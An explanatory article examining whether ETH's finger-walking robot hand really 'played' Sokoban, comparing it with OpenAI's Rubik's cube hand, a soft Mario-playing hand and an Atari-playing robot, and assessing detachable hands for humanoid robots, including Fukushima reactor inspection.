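Sokoban, a game from the early 1980s whose name is Japanese for "warehouse keeper", can be played with just the four arrow keys. The player sees a small warehouse from above, divided into squares, and each key press moves a worker one square up, down, left or right. If the worker walks into a box and the square beyond the box is free, the box moves one square in the same direction. The worker can push only one box at a time and can never pull. To complete a level, the player has to get every box onto a marked square.

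Because the worker can't pull boxes, one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never move again, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. But Sokoban has no time limit, and nothing moves until the player presses a key, so the player can think for as long as they like before each move.

Kazemipour and colleagues report success on two levels. The ETH hand completed a level with one box in 9 moves and a level with two boxes in 12, and neither level has a shorter solution. The operator issued every move as a command for one arrow key. The researchers don't say how many attempts the hand needed. Their picture caption for the two-box level counts 12 key presses, so that run, at least, contained no misses or repeats. (Leong's headline mentions "Retro PC Games" in the plural, but Sokoban is the only game in the paper.)

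The researchers don't say who worked out the solutions either. For levels this short, a patient person or a simple program could have worked them out beforehand. In that case the operator may have been reading keys off a list, with nobody making decisions about the game while the hand pressed them.

### Who did what

Playing a game on a keyboard involves seeing the state of the game, deciding on a move and pressing the key. A person does these steps so easily that they are hard to tell apart. In the ETH laboratory they were separate, and the division between people and machines varied from skill to skill.

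| Skill | Seeing the surroundings | Deciding what to do | Moving the fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The operator, by eye | The operator chose speed and direction with a gamepad | Crawling policy |
| Getting up | Nobody; the hand sensed only its own posture | The goal was always the same: stand up | Recovery policy, then a fixed program for the last 1.5 seconds |
| Pressing keys | The operator, who lined up the keyboard and could watch the screen | The operator named every key | Keyboard policy |
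| Pushing the cube | An overhead camera | The researchers set the target, and the policy chose how to approach and push | Pushing policy |

The hand therefore made more decisions when it pushed a real box than when it "played" Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. But the real task was not much of a puzzle, because on an open table the hand can in principle walk round a cube it has pushed too far and push it back, which Sokoban's walls prevent.

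In the game, the hand did only the pressing, while keeping its balance. Фокин wrote that the robot "controlled" a character in Sokoban, which is a good choice of verb because a gamepad also controls a character without playing the game.

### How one missed key can lose a level

The example is an open three-by-three-square room with walls on all sides. W is the worker, B is the box and G is the marked square.

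```
W . .
G B .
. . .
```

To push the box left onto G, the worker has to stand to the right of it. The quickest way there is along the top row and down one square, so the shortest solution is Right, Right, Down, Left.

Suppose the hand misses one press of Right while the operator reads the keys from a list without looking at the screen. The worker takes only one step along the top row and stops directly above the box. The next key, Down, should only have moved the worker, but it now pushes the box against the bottom wall. The level can no longer be won, because the worker would have to stand where the wall is to push the box back up.

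Other misses do less harm. If the hand misses Down, the final Left moves the worker back along the top row, and the box stays where it was. If only the final Left fails, pressing it again completes the level. Pressing a wrong arrow can do as much harm as missing one. If the first press is Down instead of Right, the worker ends up to the left of the box, and the next Right pushes the box against the right-hand wall.

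If each press registers with probability *p*, and misses are independent, all *n* presses in a sequence register with probability *p*ⁿ. In the keyboard test, the hand pressed the correct key in 29 of 32 commands, so *p* is about 0.906. All four keys would then register in 67 percent of runs. In 15 percent, the hand would miss exactly one Right and then press Down, which loses the level. In the remaining runs, the level would be unfinished but still solvable.

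At the same rate, the hand would enter a 9-move solution without a failure 41 percent of the time and a 12-move solution 31 percent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because all three failures in the keyboard test followed an Up command. The solution for the small room contains no Up, so the hand would probably have done better than 67 percent. A solution with several Ups would have been riskier. To take a made-up number, if eight of the 32 commands were Up, the key worked five times out of eight, and three Ups would all register only about 24 percent of the time.

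Kazemipour and colleagues don't list the keys in their two solutions. The runs may have been clean because the keyboard was better aligned that day or because the solutions contained few Ups, or the hand may have needed several attempts to achieve them. The hand can make 12 correct presses in a row, but the runs are little evidence of how often it does.

Longer levels would need much more reliable pressing. For a 90 percent chance of finishing without a failed press, each press has to work 99.1 percent of the time in a 12-move solution and 99.9 percent in a 100-move solution.

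The task is far easier when an operator watches the screen. If the first Right fails, the operator sees that the worker hasn't moved and commands Right again. The game waits for the next key, so the miss adds a second or two. With repeats allowed, a missed key would no longer put the level at risk, and a 12-move solution would take about 13 commands on average at the overall success rate.

Watching helps less with a wrong arrow, because the box may already have moved by the time the operator notices. Many versions of Sokoban have an undo key that takes back the last move, which would rescue the level in the small room if somebody saw the mistake. However, the ETH hand learned only the four arrows, so the operator would have to press undo for it, or the researchers would have to train a fifth press location. In the keyboard test, the wrong key was always Right Shift, which normally does nothing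 in a game like this, so an attentive operator could repair the errors the hand actually made.

### Whether the presser is the player

When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, members of its team moved the pieces for it. Nobody credits them with beating Kasparov, because they didn't choose the moves. Similarly, if somebody who cannot use their hands tells a helper which arrow key to press in Sokoban, the person giving the instructions is the one playing, not the helper. The ETH hand was in the helper's position, and in that sense DeGeurin's claim that the hand can play a video game is wrong.

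Pressing buttons well is part of playing many games. In a fast game, a player who knows exactly what to do can still lose by jumping too late. DeGeurin was probably thinking of dexterity when he wrote that the hand has enough "finesse" to play a rudimentary computer game while balancing. But dexterity is a weak reason to say that the hand played Sokoban, because it makes no difference to the game how gracefully or quickly a key is pressed. Nearly everything that makes one Sokoban player better than another is in the choice of moves, and the hand had no part in choosing them.

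### The argument over OpenAI's Rubik's cube

A similar argument broke out in 2019, when OpenAI showed a robot hand restoring a scrambled Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained the policy in simulation. The hand stood in a fixed cage, so it didn't have to support itself, but it faced a related problem because the fingers that turned the cube also had to hold it.

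An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves. It gave the hand one goal at a time, either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the cube to bring a different face to the top. Three cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation. The researchers measured how far each face had turned using either the same cameras or sensors built into a modified cube. Akkaya and colleagues write that the key problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence".

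OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), also names Kociemba's algorithm. A footnote explains that the researchers concentrated on perception and dexterous manipulation because those were still difficult for machines. Finding the moves was not difficult. Wiltz (2019) reports in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that a purpose-built MIT robot had already solved a cube in 0.38 seconds the year before.

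The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the word "solving". Wiltz reports that Marcus's main complaint was that the hand followed an algorithm that could already solve the cube. Marcus called the work impressive but mischaracterized, and suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". He also criticized the low success rate and the sensors in the cube.

The Next Web reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Marcus answered that he was stating facts. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but disliked what he called "weapons-grade press releases".

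OpenAI had a fair defence. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* notes that OpenAI made clear in both the paper and the announcement that the project was not about deriving the solution. But Marcus was right that the title misled people. The Next Web quotes a Washington Post headline that said the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human". Even Wiltz, in an article about this dispute, writes that OpenAI taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube", but the policy learned only to flip the cube and turn its faces.

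The argument about success rates is easier to check. Akkaya and colleagues tested their best policy ten times on a scramble that needed 43 successful steps (26 face turns and 17 flips). For easier setup, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one. With the sensor-equipped cube, the hand completed all 43 steps in two of the ten trials and at least half of them in six. With cameras alone, it completed half the steps in two trials and all of them in none.

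Marcus said that the success rate for a full scramble without sensors in the cube was zero, and Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied "Not true Gary". The published table supports Marcus, showing no successes in ten attempts at that test. Zaremba may have been thinking of easier scrambles or of runs outside the table. Ten failures also can't prove that success was impossible, since the 95 percent Wilson interval for the success rate extends to 28 percent.

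The cube results show how quickly small errors add up in a long sequence. If each step were independent and equally reliable, a 20 percent chance of completing all 43 steps would mean about 96 percent reliability per step. That is better than the ETH hand's 91 percent in its keyboard test, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A wrong turn of a Rubik's cube can also always be reversed, unlike some wrong moves in Sokoban. Akkaya and colleagues saw the hand sometimes turn the wrong face, turn it back and continue with the original goal. The policy could do this because it received the state of the cube, whereas the ETH policy received no information about the state of the game.

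"Solving" describes OpenAI's demonstration more accurately than "playing" describes ETH's. OpenAI's hand didn't choose the moves, but the whole system, including its cameras and solver, saw the cube, chose the moves and carried them out. ETH's system could only carry out the moves, while a person watched the game and chose them.

### A soft hand that finished a Mario level

The University of Maryland (2021) announced that its engineers had 3D-printed a soft robotic hand that could play Nintendo's Super Mario Bros. "and win". Fluid pressure bends the fingers. Each finger usually needs its own control line, but the engineers gave the hand printed, valve-like circuits that respond to the strength of a single input pressure. At low pressure only the first finger pressed the controller, which made Mario walk, while high pressure made him jump.

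A fixed program switched the pressure between off, low, medium and high, and the hand completed the first level in less than 90 seconds. The program could work without input from the screen because the level is the same every time. The engineers had made all the decisions before the game began, so the hand would have pressed the same buttons even if an unexpected enemy had appeared.

Whether the Maryland hand played Mario depends on how broadly one defines "played". People say a player piano plays a tune, although a roll of punched paper determines every note. But they usually expect someone playing a game to act differently if the game goes differently, and the Maryland hand clearly fails to meet that standard, as does the ETH hand.

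But the choice of game made the Maryland demonstration more informative about the hand. A single mistake can end a Mario run immediately, which the University of Maryland gives as a reason for using the game. The hand had to press the right button at the right time throughout the level. The program could easily have allowed for a constant delay, but an unpredictable one could have dropped Mario into a pit. In Sokoban, the time the ETH hand took over each press could have varied without affecting the result.

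### A robot that learned to play Atari

Physical Atari, a system that Javed and colleagues published in 2026, comes much closer to playing in the ordinary sense. A camera films a five-inch screen showing an old Atari game. A computer processes the picture and chooses one of 18 actions, such as up, up and right, or fire. A small robot with three motors then moves the joystick and presses the button on an ordinary Atari controller.

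A neural network learned the strategy from the camera picture and the reward, starting with no knowledge of the game. Since the computer had no direct connection to the game's score, the researchers displayed the reward as coded markers beside the game. Other markers in the corners of the screen helped the software find the picture. The network chose a new action 15 times a second, but about once in 64 choices the software picked one at random so that it would keep trying new things.

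The system learned six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the researchers repeated each game at least four times. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The average reward rose in all six games, though the researchers used it to measure learning, not to compare the robot with human players.

Unlike Sokoban, these games keep running between moves. Javed and colleagues measured the delay by showing a marker on the screen that called for a particular joystick movement, then timing how long the controller took to register it. The delay was about 165 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time, not including the time a neural network needs to choose an action. At 60 frames a second, the game advances about ten frames in that time, so in Pong the policy has to move the paddle to where the ball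 will be.

This makes play sensitive to small differences between robots. Policies that had learned for six hours on one robot did worse in all six games when the researchers tested them on a second robot and controller of the same design. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the researchers let the policies continue learning on the second robot, performance improved again.

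If the ETH researchers switched to a second WUJI hand, a slightly slower finger would do no harm in Sokoban, but a slightly misplaced one might hit the wrong key. They report no keyboard test on a second hand.

Javed and colleagues' joystick robot learned which action to choose, so it does play its games itself. Its pressing is simple because its motors move to positions that people set in advance and it never has to balance. It would be useless on gravel. In the ETH project, the policy learned how to press, and a person chose the action.

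### If a program chose the Sokoban moves

A program could easily replace the operator's decisions on small levels. It could use breadth-first search, which lists every position the player can reach with one key press, then every new position after two, and so on until a position solves the level. The first solution it finds is also the shortest, because it tries all the shorter sequences first.

In the three-by-three room, the first key press can move the worker right or down, which gives two new positions. Two presses lead to four new positions, and three presses to eight. In one of those eight, the worker is to the right of the box, and pressing Left from there solves the level. The program has listed only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 positions.

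The program can save work by recognizing lost positions. In two of the four positions after the second key, the box is against a wall with no marked square along it. If the program skips those two and the positions that follow from them, it lists only seven positions before it finds the solution.

The amount of work grows quickly with the level. If a room has *n* squares and *b* identical boxes, the boxes and the worker can be arranged in

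C(*n*, *b*) × (*n* − *b*)

ways, where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* squares out of *n*. The small room has 9 × 8 = 72 arrangements. A room with 20 squares and two boxes has 190 × 18 = 3,420, still almost nothing for a computer. With 50 squares and ten boxes, the number is about 411 billion, and a program checking a million a second would need nearly five days to get through them all. Serious solvers avoid most of that work by discarding hopeless positions early. Computer scientists have proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so probably no method is fast on every large level, but this has little bearing on a level with a 12-move solution.

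A program could also learn Sokoban by trial and error, as Physical Atari learned its games, but this would be a roundabout way to solve small levels with known rules. An untrained player would rarely succeed by luck. In the three-by-three room, the first push decides the game, because it moves the box against one of the four walls and only one of them has the marked square. A player who starts at the top left and presses arrows at random makes the right first push in one game out of eight. In a larger level with several boxes, the chance would be tiny, so the program would have very few successes to learn from. In many Atari games, by contrast, even a poor player scores some points.

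To connect a search program to the ETH hand, the researchers would need to give the program the layout of the level and let it send the key commands in place of the operator. If it sent the whole solution without checking that each key registered, one missed press of the right arrow could still lose the level. With access to the keyboard's USB signals, the program could detect a missed key and send the command again before continuing. If the hand pressed a wrong arrow, the program could work out the new position and search for a solution from there, unless the level was already lost.

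The program wouldn't need a camera, because Sokoban has no chance or hidden information. The starting layout and the sequence of registered keys determine exactly where the worker and boxes are. Reading the level from the screen would be closer to what a person does, but it would test image recognition rather than the hand.

With such a program, the headlines would be accurate about the system as a whole, since software and hand together would play Sokoban without a person choosing the moves. For the fingers, nothing would change. (The program could just as well send the moves straight to the game and leave out the hand.)

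A camera on the hand would be a more demanding addition. Öz lists onboard vision among the researchers' next goals. To play without a person's help, the hand would need a view of both the screen and the keys, which are in different directions. The camera would also move with the hand, which leaned by up to 7.7 degrees in the keyboard test. If the screen were half a metre away, that lean could shift the centre of the camera's view by almost seven centimetres, so the software would have to correct for the hand's movement to locate anything.

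## The case for a hand that leaves a humanoid robot's arm

The keyboard and cube tests are preparation for a job the ETH hand can't do yet. A larger robot would set it down beside a narrow opening. The hand would walk in, press a control or move an object, and come back out for the robot to collect.

A hand that leaves its arm can travel beyond the arm's reach and through any gap big enough for the hand alone. An attached hand can go only as far as the shoulder allows, and the arm needs a joint at every bend in the route. The WUJI hand already has 20 motors, so it can walk on its fingers without what Kazemipour and colleagues call a separate locomotion mechanism. The electronics that made it self-contained weigh 80 grams. A humanoid robot could use the same hand for its usual work and for occasional jobs in tight spaces, instead of bringing a second machine. Popular Science imagined something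 similar for EPFL's hand, with a humanoid that does factory work and then sends its hand to rummage in a cluttered corner.

For this to help a humanoid robot, five things have to be true:

- There are useful jobs in places the robot's arm can't reach.
- The hand can find its way in and locate its target.
- It can do the job once it is there.
- It can come off the arm, return and reattach.
- It does all this better than a longer arm, another small robot or a network connection would.

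### Places an arm cannot reach

The best-documented cases come from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which runs the plant, is trying to find out what is inside the containment vessels, the sealed shells around the reactors. At Unit 3 it had an opening only about 14 centimetres across. TEPCO (2026) explained in August that a wider route would take time to build, so it used small camera drones. Each drone measured 13 by 12 by 4 centimetres, and TEPCO (2026) counted 21 flights in 11 days. Newsday reports that the remote-controlled drones flew one at a time around debris and broken equipment and filmed near the bottom of the reactor's pressure vessel.

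The opening at Unit 2 is large enough for a very long robotic arm, which went in on 2 October, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). TEPCO plans to spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables with high-pressure water and filming and mapping the interior. It expects to start collecting a few grams of melted fuel debris next year.

So robots do have useful work in places that an ordinary arm can't reach. But the work at Fukushima consists of looking, measuring, cutting and collecting, none of which requires pressing buttons. Controls designed for human fingers are usually within reach of a human arm, so a humanoid with arms like a person's should be able to reach most of them too. Kazemipour and colleagues hope that walking hands will make robots more versatile in "the spaces and interfaces built for people", but a humanoid should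 need a detachable hand least in those places.

The best reply is that buildings change after they're built. A collapsed shelf may block the way to a valve, or someone may have pushed a cabinet in front of a fuse box. People also reach awkward controls by lying on their backs or squeezing a shoulder into a gap, which a humanoid robot may be too bulky to do.

Retrieving lost objects is a better reason for a detachable hand than operating controls, because things fall into places that nobody designed for access. EPFL quotes Aude Billard on the difficulty of reaching under furniture and behind shelves. Smithsonian magazine reports that her former colleague Xiao Gao suggested a crawling hand could fetch dropped objects from a water pipe or a submarine's engine room. Jacobs adds pipeline inspection and mechanical repair in *This robotic hand can crawl away from its arm to grab things*. These uses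 are all suggestions, and Scimex's *Handy robot can crawl and pick up objects* describes work in confined spaces as a subject for future research.

Beckendorf also mentions that the hand could detach and walk to something beyond the arm's reach. This would help an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a humanoid can usually walk there itself.

### Finding the way in

In the laboratory the operator could steer the hand by watching it, but nobody can watch it inside a closed space, and the hand has no camera.

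Walking by heading alone would not be accurate enough to hit a keyboard key, which is less than two centimetres wide. Without correction, the hand's drift to the right would put it about 14 centimetres off course after half a metre. The heading controller removes most of that drift, but the researchers counted a heading as reached within five degrees, and a steady five-degree error would still put the hand more than four centimetres to one side over the same distance.

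Kazemipour and colleagues plan to solve this with onboard perception. For the keyboard, they suggest visual registration, in which software finds the keys in a camera image and works out where they are relative to the hand. They also want the hand to track itself and the object it is pushing, so that it could push objects outside the overhead camera's view.

A camera can be light. World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor* reports that each drone carried cameras and LED lights and weighed 95 grams, including the battery. People steered the drones remotely, so the hand would not have to navigate on its own either. If it sent video to its operator, the operator could steer it with the same gamepad as before.

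The surroundings could cause trouble, though. Concrete weakens a 2.4 GHz radio signal and a steel wall can block it, and the researchers have not reported testing the gamepad link in such a place. Radiation also damages cameras. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) reports that cameras for the long arm fell short of their manufacturer's specified radiation resistance in tests. TEPCO switched to another type. Those cameras will also wear out during the work, so a second robot outside the reactor will replace them as needed, but the ETH hand would have no second robot to do this.

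Automatic alignment would also require the hand to move itself into position. In the laboratory, the operator moved the keyboard to suit the hand, but a control panel stays where it is. The hand could step around until the right key was at one of its four learned press locations, but nobody has shown that it can step so precisely. The researchers could instead train a policy that receives the key's position from the camera and moves the finger there. This seems more promising because their pushing policy already uses the cube's changing position.

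### What the hand could do once inside

Even with good vision, the hand could apply only modest forces, because it has nothing to brace itself against. When a robot with arms presses a stiff button, its weight keeps it in place. The ETH hand weighs about 8 newtons, so pressing down any harder than that would lift it off its other fingers, however strong its motors are.

A button on a wall is more difficult. Pushing it with a force *F* at a height *h* tips the hand over backwards when

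*F* × *h* > *W* × *d*,

where *W* is the hand's weight and *d* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the rear edge of its support polygon. For a button 10 centimetres above the floor and an invented *d* of 5 centimetres, the limit is 8 × 5 / 10 = 4 newtons. With the friction that the researchers measured, the fingertips would start to slide at about 7 newtons, so the hand would tip first. Four newtons is plenty for a keyboard key, but it would not turn a stiff valve. Most wall panels are also far above the reach of a hand 20 centimetres long. The larger robot would have to put it on a shelf or ledge at the right height.

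The cube in the pushing test was lighter than a golf ball, and the hand could probably push heavier things. If the coefficient of friction between object and floor is 0.5, a push of 7 newtons would keep about 1.4 kilograms moving. But the hand has to lift its fingers to step, and it would probably slip or tip well before reaching that limit.

Pushing is enough for an object on a smooth floor. To bring something over a door sill, the hand would have to carry it, which the ETH hand has not yet done.

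Carrying objects may be especially hard for a human-like hand because most grips use the thumb, which is the only leg on its side of the hand. If the thumb and index finger held an object, the hand would have to stand on the other three fingertips, which are almost in a row. It would fall unless it could lean far enough to bring its centre of mass over that narrow strip.

EPFL's hand avoids this problem. *Could You Lend Me a Hand?* describes a five-fingered version that crawls on three fingers and holds an object with the other two. Its fingers also bend backwards, so it can lift the object clear of the crawling fingers.

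The case for sending in a *hand* depends heavily on grasping, since a robot needs no fingers to press a button or push a box. The ETH hand might still manage some jobs without a grip. It could drag an object with a hook, carry in a line for the larger robot to pull, or press a reset button.

### Getting back onto the arm

Docking is the least speculative part of the plan, because EPFL's hand and Handroid have both reattached themselves to an arm. The ETH hand would need a connector, and there may not be much room for one. DeGeurin notes that the battery and computer sit near where the hand would normally join a wrist. Öz lists automatic detachment and reconnection among the project's future goals.

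Making sure the hand comes back at all is harder. TEPCO has planned for a breakdown of its long arm. Whenever the arm stays inside the reactor, the operators are to straighten it so that they can remove it easily in an emergency. They also watch the motor currents for early signs of a fault, and tests confirmed that they could withdraw the arm even if all its cameras failed. If the tip fails, they plan to cut it off and recover the rest. Most of these precautions depend on the arm still being connected to something outside. A detached hand has no such connection, so if it can't walk back, somebody must go in to retrieve it.

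The fall-recovery results allow a rough estimate of the risk of losing the hand. Suppose that it falls on one trip in ten, fails to get up after 16 percent of falls, as in the laboratory, and is lost whenever it fails to get up. It would then be lost on 1.6 percent of trips, and a humanoid that sent it out once a week would have a 55 percent chance of losing it within 50 weeks. A second attempt at getting up would lower that chance to about 12 percent if it worked as often as the first. But if the hand's fingers had caught on one another, as in the laboratory failures, it might have to untangle them first.

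As a precaution, the hand could be attached to a cord so that the larger robot could pull it out if it got stuck. A cable could also carry power and video, which would solve the radio problem. The hand would then be tethered, and the cord might snag on corners, but it would probably still be worth having for a job in a pipe or a reactor.

### One hand missing and a heavier wrist

While its hand was away, the humanoid could not carry a large box or hold a jar and unscrew the lid. This may not matter much for a few minutes, since the robot would mostly be waiting, and its other hand could hold a lamp or feed out the cord. But it would have to finish any two-handed work, such as removing a heavy cover, before releasing the hand. If the hand never came back, the robot would be one-handed until somebody fitted a new one.

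EPFL reports that its hand, when it has more than five fingers, can unscrew the cap of a large bottle or drive a screw into wood without help from another hand. A humanoid with two such hands could do more with the remaining hand while the other was detached.

The robot carries the extra weight even on days when the hand never leaves the arm. With the arm stretched out and the hand 60 centimetres from the shoulder, the 80-gram module adds about 0.5 newton-metres to the load on the shoulder motor, about 11 percent more than the 4.3 newton-metres from the bare hand. A camera and docking connector would add more. The added load is tolerable, but it reduces how much the arm can lift.

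Designers have often tried to keep weight away from the end of a robot's arm. *Bioinspiration and Biomimetic Art in Robotic Grippers* describes the Stanford-JPL hand, whose motors sat on the forearm and pulled cables running past the wrist. This made the hand smaller and reduced the effects of its weight and inertia. But such a hand can't leave the arm and walk, because the motors that move its fingers are on the forearm.

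A detachable hand therefore needs its motors inside, which can make it weaker. According to *Integrated linkage-driven dexterous anthropomorphic robotic hand*, most hands that contain all their own motors and have many independently driven joints grip weakly. The same paper presents an exception that weighs 1.1 kilograms and presses with 34 newtons at the fingertip. That is more than twice the force MYBOTSHOP lists for the WUJI hand, but the arm has to carry about 360 grams more.

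The humanoid could reduce the permanent load by keeping the battery and computer in a pouch and attaching them only when needed. But a humanoid with a pouch could carry a small robot in it instead. The Fukushima drones weighed 95 grams with everything included, only 15 grams more than the module on the ETH hand's back, which has no camera.

### Long arms, small robots and network connections

The simplest alternative to a detachable hand is a stick. A humanoid that keeps both hands can hold a rod with a camera or hook at the end and reach a metre or more into a straight gap. TEPCO used a more elaborate version of this method at Unit 2, where it collected debris with a telescopic device before the long arm was ready. Two rounds yielded about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press, so reaching in from outside is not always easy either.

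The long arm shows how hard it is to reach something along a complicated route. IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) describes a 22-metre, 4.6-ton arm with 18 axes of movement. IRID, a Japanese research institute for nuclear decommissioning, began the project in 2017 and delivered the arm to the plant only in April 2026. The arm has one to two centimetres of clearance at the entrance. In July, the brake on one joint would not release, and TEPCO concluded that the joint's motor needed replacing.

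An 818-gram hand looks much simpler than the long arm, but it would be an alternative only for light work. The arm can carry cutting tools, up to eight cameras and instruments for measuring radiation, and its operators can pull it out again.

Drones are better than the hand at looking around, for example to find out what is behind a wall. They can fly over rubble and reach high places, although a flight lasts only about 13 minutes. A robot that stands on the ground is better at pushing firmly, because drones weigh less than one newton and have nothing to stand on.

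Other walking robots can push too. *Calf-Integrated Arms for Bimanual Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2026) mentions four-legged robots that use a bare leg to press buttons or push objects. Others carry an arm on their backs, which can grasp but has to reach past the legs to pick something up from the floor. A quadruped small enough to fit through the same opening could in principle do everything the hand has done, and its left-right symmetry would make it easier to train. On a flat floor, a wheeled robot would be simpler still.

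Speed makes little difference between these machines on a short trip. Jacobs reports that Digby Chappell of the Oxford Robotics Institute found the EPFL hand's crawling speed modest. The ETH hand is also slow, but at its average speed it would cover a metre in 11 seconds.

Snake robots fit into narrow passages because they are long and thin. *A Thesis on Loco-Manipulation with Non-impulsive Contact-Implicit Planning in a Slithering Robot* (2024) describes a robot that uses its slithering body both to travel and to move objects, so it too needs no separate drive. Related machines called continuum robots bend along their whole length, like an elephant's trunk. An operator can feed one in from outside, power it through its body and pull it back out, which avoids the worst risks of a free-walking hand. Both types suit pipes better than a hand that has to spread five fingers on a floor. The hand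 would have more room to use its fingers in a cabinet or under a sofa.

Sometimes no robot needs to go in. Many devices accept commands over a network, and a computer can receive keystrokes through a cable or a remote connection, so typing is a particularly weak reason to send a hand. Owners can also fit a small motor to a switch they expect to operate remotely. The hand is more useful when nobody prepared for the job. An old machine may have no connection, the network may have failed in an accident, or the owner may have kept the equipment offline for security.

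Each rival therefore does at least one of these jobs better than the ETH hand, usually with fewer ways to fail. The hand's remaining advantage is that a humanoid would already have it. A robot working in a house or factory can't carry a drone, a snake robot and a quadruped in case it needs one of them. A hand that can do any of their jobs, even badly, might still justify 80 grams and a connector, provided it reliably returns to the arm.

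### Human-like or symmetric fingers

The researchers at EPFL would start with their own symmetric hand. It is clearly the better design for fetching things, on present evidence, because it can crawl while holding objects.

For walking alone, the advantage seems smaller. Yanko Design's *This 6-Fingered Robot Hand Crawls Away From Its Own Arm*, a design blog post, reports that the symmetric layout crawls 5 to 10 percent farther than asymmetric ones. The five fingers of a human-like hand also suit crawling. Popular Science reports that going from three fingers to five improved crawling, while further fingers helped less because each one adds weight and is more likely to hit its neighbours.

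The symmetric hand's rigid palm is 16 centimetres across, so it could not get through the 14-centimetre opening at Unit 3 at any angle. A hand with human proportions would probably fit if the larger robot pushed it through with its fingers straight, but it would need more room to stand up and walk.

The ETH researchers' best argument is that companies will build human-like hands anyway. According to Popular Science, companies such as Figure and Tesla are investing heavily in them so that their humanoids can do people's jobs without special equipment. If these hands contain their own motors, making them walk could take little more than new software and some electronics. EPFL's approach would require a humanoid maker to replace the hand.

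DeGeurin calls equal fingers a significant design compromise, because unequal fingers and an opposed thumb help people handle so many tools. If a humanoid's hand spent 99 hours on the arm for every hour on the floor, crawling 10 percent faster would save only about five minutes. Even slight clumsiness with tools would waste more time than that. A symmetric hand might not be clumsier, since EPFL's reproduced 33 types of human grasp. But Nancy Pollard has doubts about how hard its fingers can press and how well they can move an object they hold, which is the work a humanoid's hand would do most of the time.

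The human-like hand is therefore the more sensible choice for a humanoid that only occasionally sends its hand off to press or push something. An industrial arm that regularly has to fetch objects from beyond its reach doesn't need to look human, and EPFL's hand would suit it better.

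## What the hand would need to be useful on a humanoid robot's arm

DeGeurin's claim that the ETH hand could help humanoids may also mean that the WUJI hand could be a good ordinary hand, whether or not it ever detaches from the wrist.

An ordinary hand needs dexterity, the ability to handle many kinds of objects and tools well. Dexterity has at least five parts:

- independent joints, which let the fingers take many different shapes
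- grip force, both in a short squeeze and over minutes of holding
- touch sensing, which detects contact, pressure and slipping
- durability, or how many grasps and knocks the hand survives
- control that copes with objects the robot has never handled

A weakness in one ability can cancel out the benefit of another. A strong hand may crush an egg if it has no sense of touch, and a factory can't use a sensitive hand that breaks every week.

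### Humanoid hands in 2026

1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes the new hand of the company's humanoid robot, NEO. 1X had made hundreds of these hands by July and says it can produce 10,000 this year. *A fully articulated humanoid dexterous hand with human-level joint structure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents Torch-Hand, a very strong hand from Zhejiang University in China. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* gives figures for a hand the Japanese car maker is developing. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap 3D-printed research hand, which costs under $600.

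| Hand | Reported by | Motors for the fingers | Highest fingertip force | Touch sensing | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO hand | 1X | 22 | 45 N | Pressure, location and sideways force | Millions of test cycles for whole fingers |
| Torch-Hand | Li, Wang and colleagues | 16 | 65 N | None | Not yet tested |
| Honda hand | Honda | 16 | 50 N | 288 channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip | More than 450,000 test cycles |
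| CRAFT | Lin and colleagues | 15 | 15 N | None reported | One hour of repeated grasping |
| WUJI hand | Its sellers | 20 | 15 N | None | Rated for more than 300,000 grasps |

These figures come from the people who build or sell the hands, and they are hard to compare. Even joint counts can mislead. According to Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand* (2025), each finger of that research hand has four joints but only three independent motions, because the two outermost joints move together. Li, Wang and colleagues write that Torch-Hand has 21 independently driven joints, but their own comparison table lists 16 motors. The last joint of each Torch-Hand finger normally bends with the one before it. A compressible rod lets it bend separately when the finger meets an object, but no motor controls that motion. The WUJI hand, by contrast, has a motor for each of its 20 joints.

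A hand's measured force depends on its posture, how long it must sustain the force, and how it is tested. In one test of Torch-Hand's index finger, a single joint pressed with 34 newtons when straight and only 9 when bent to 90 degrees. Honda's hand can sustain its 50 newtons for 150 seconds, while 1X lists 45 newtons without a duration. Li, Wang and colleagues list 19.5 newtons for LEAP, a low-cost research hand. Lin and colleagues measured 8.67 newtons on a LEAP they had built with cheaper motors, by pulling on a bent finger until it gave way by 15 degrees.

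So the table does not prove that Torch-Hand would beat NEO's hand in the same test. The WUJI hand is probably weaker than both, but its 15 newtons are enough to hold many household objects. If the thumb and one finger each press with 15 newtons on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5, they can hold an object weighing up to 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 newtons, or about 1.5 kilograms.

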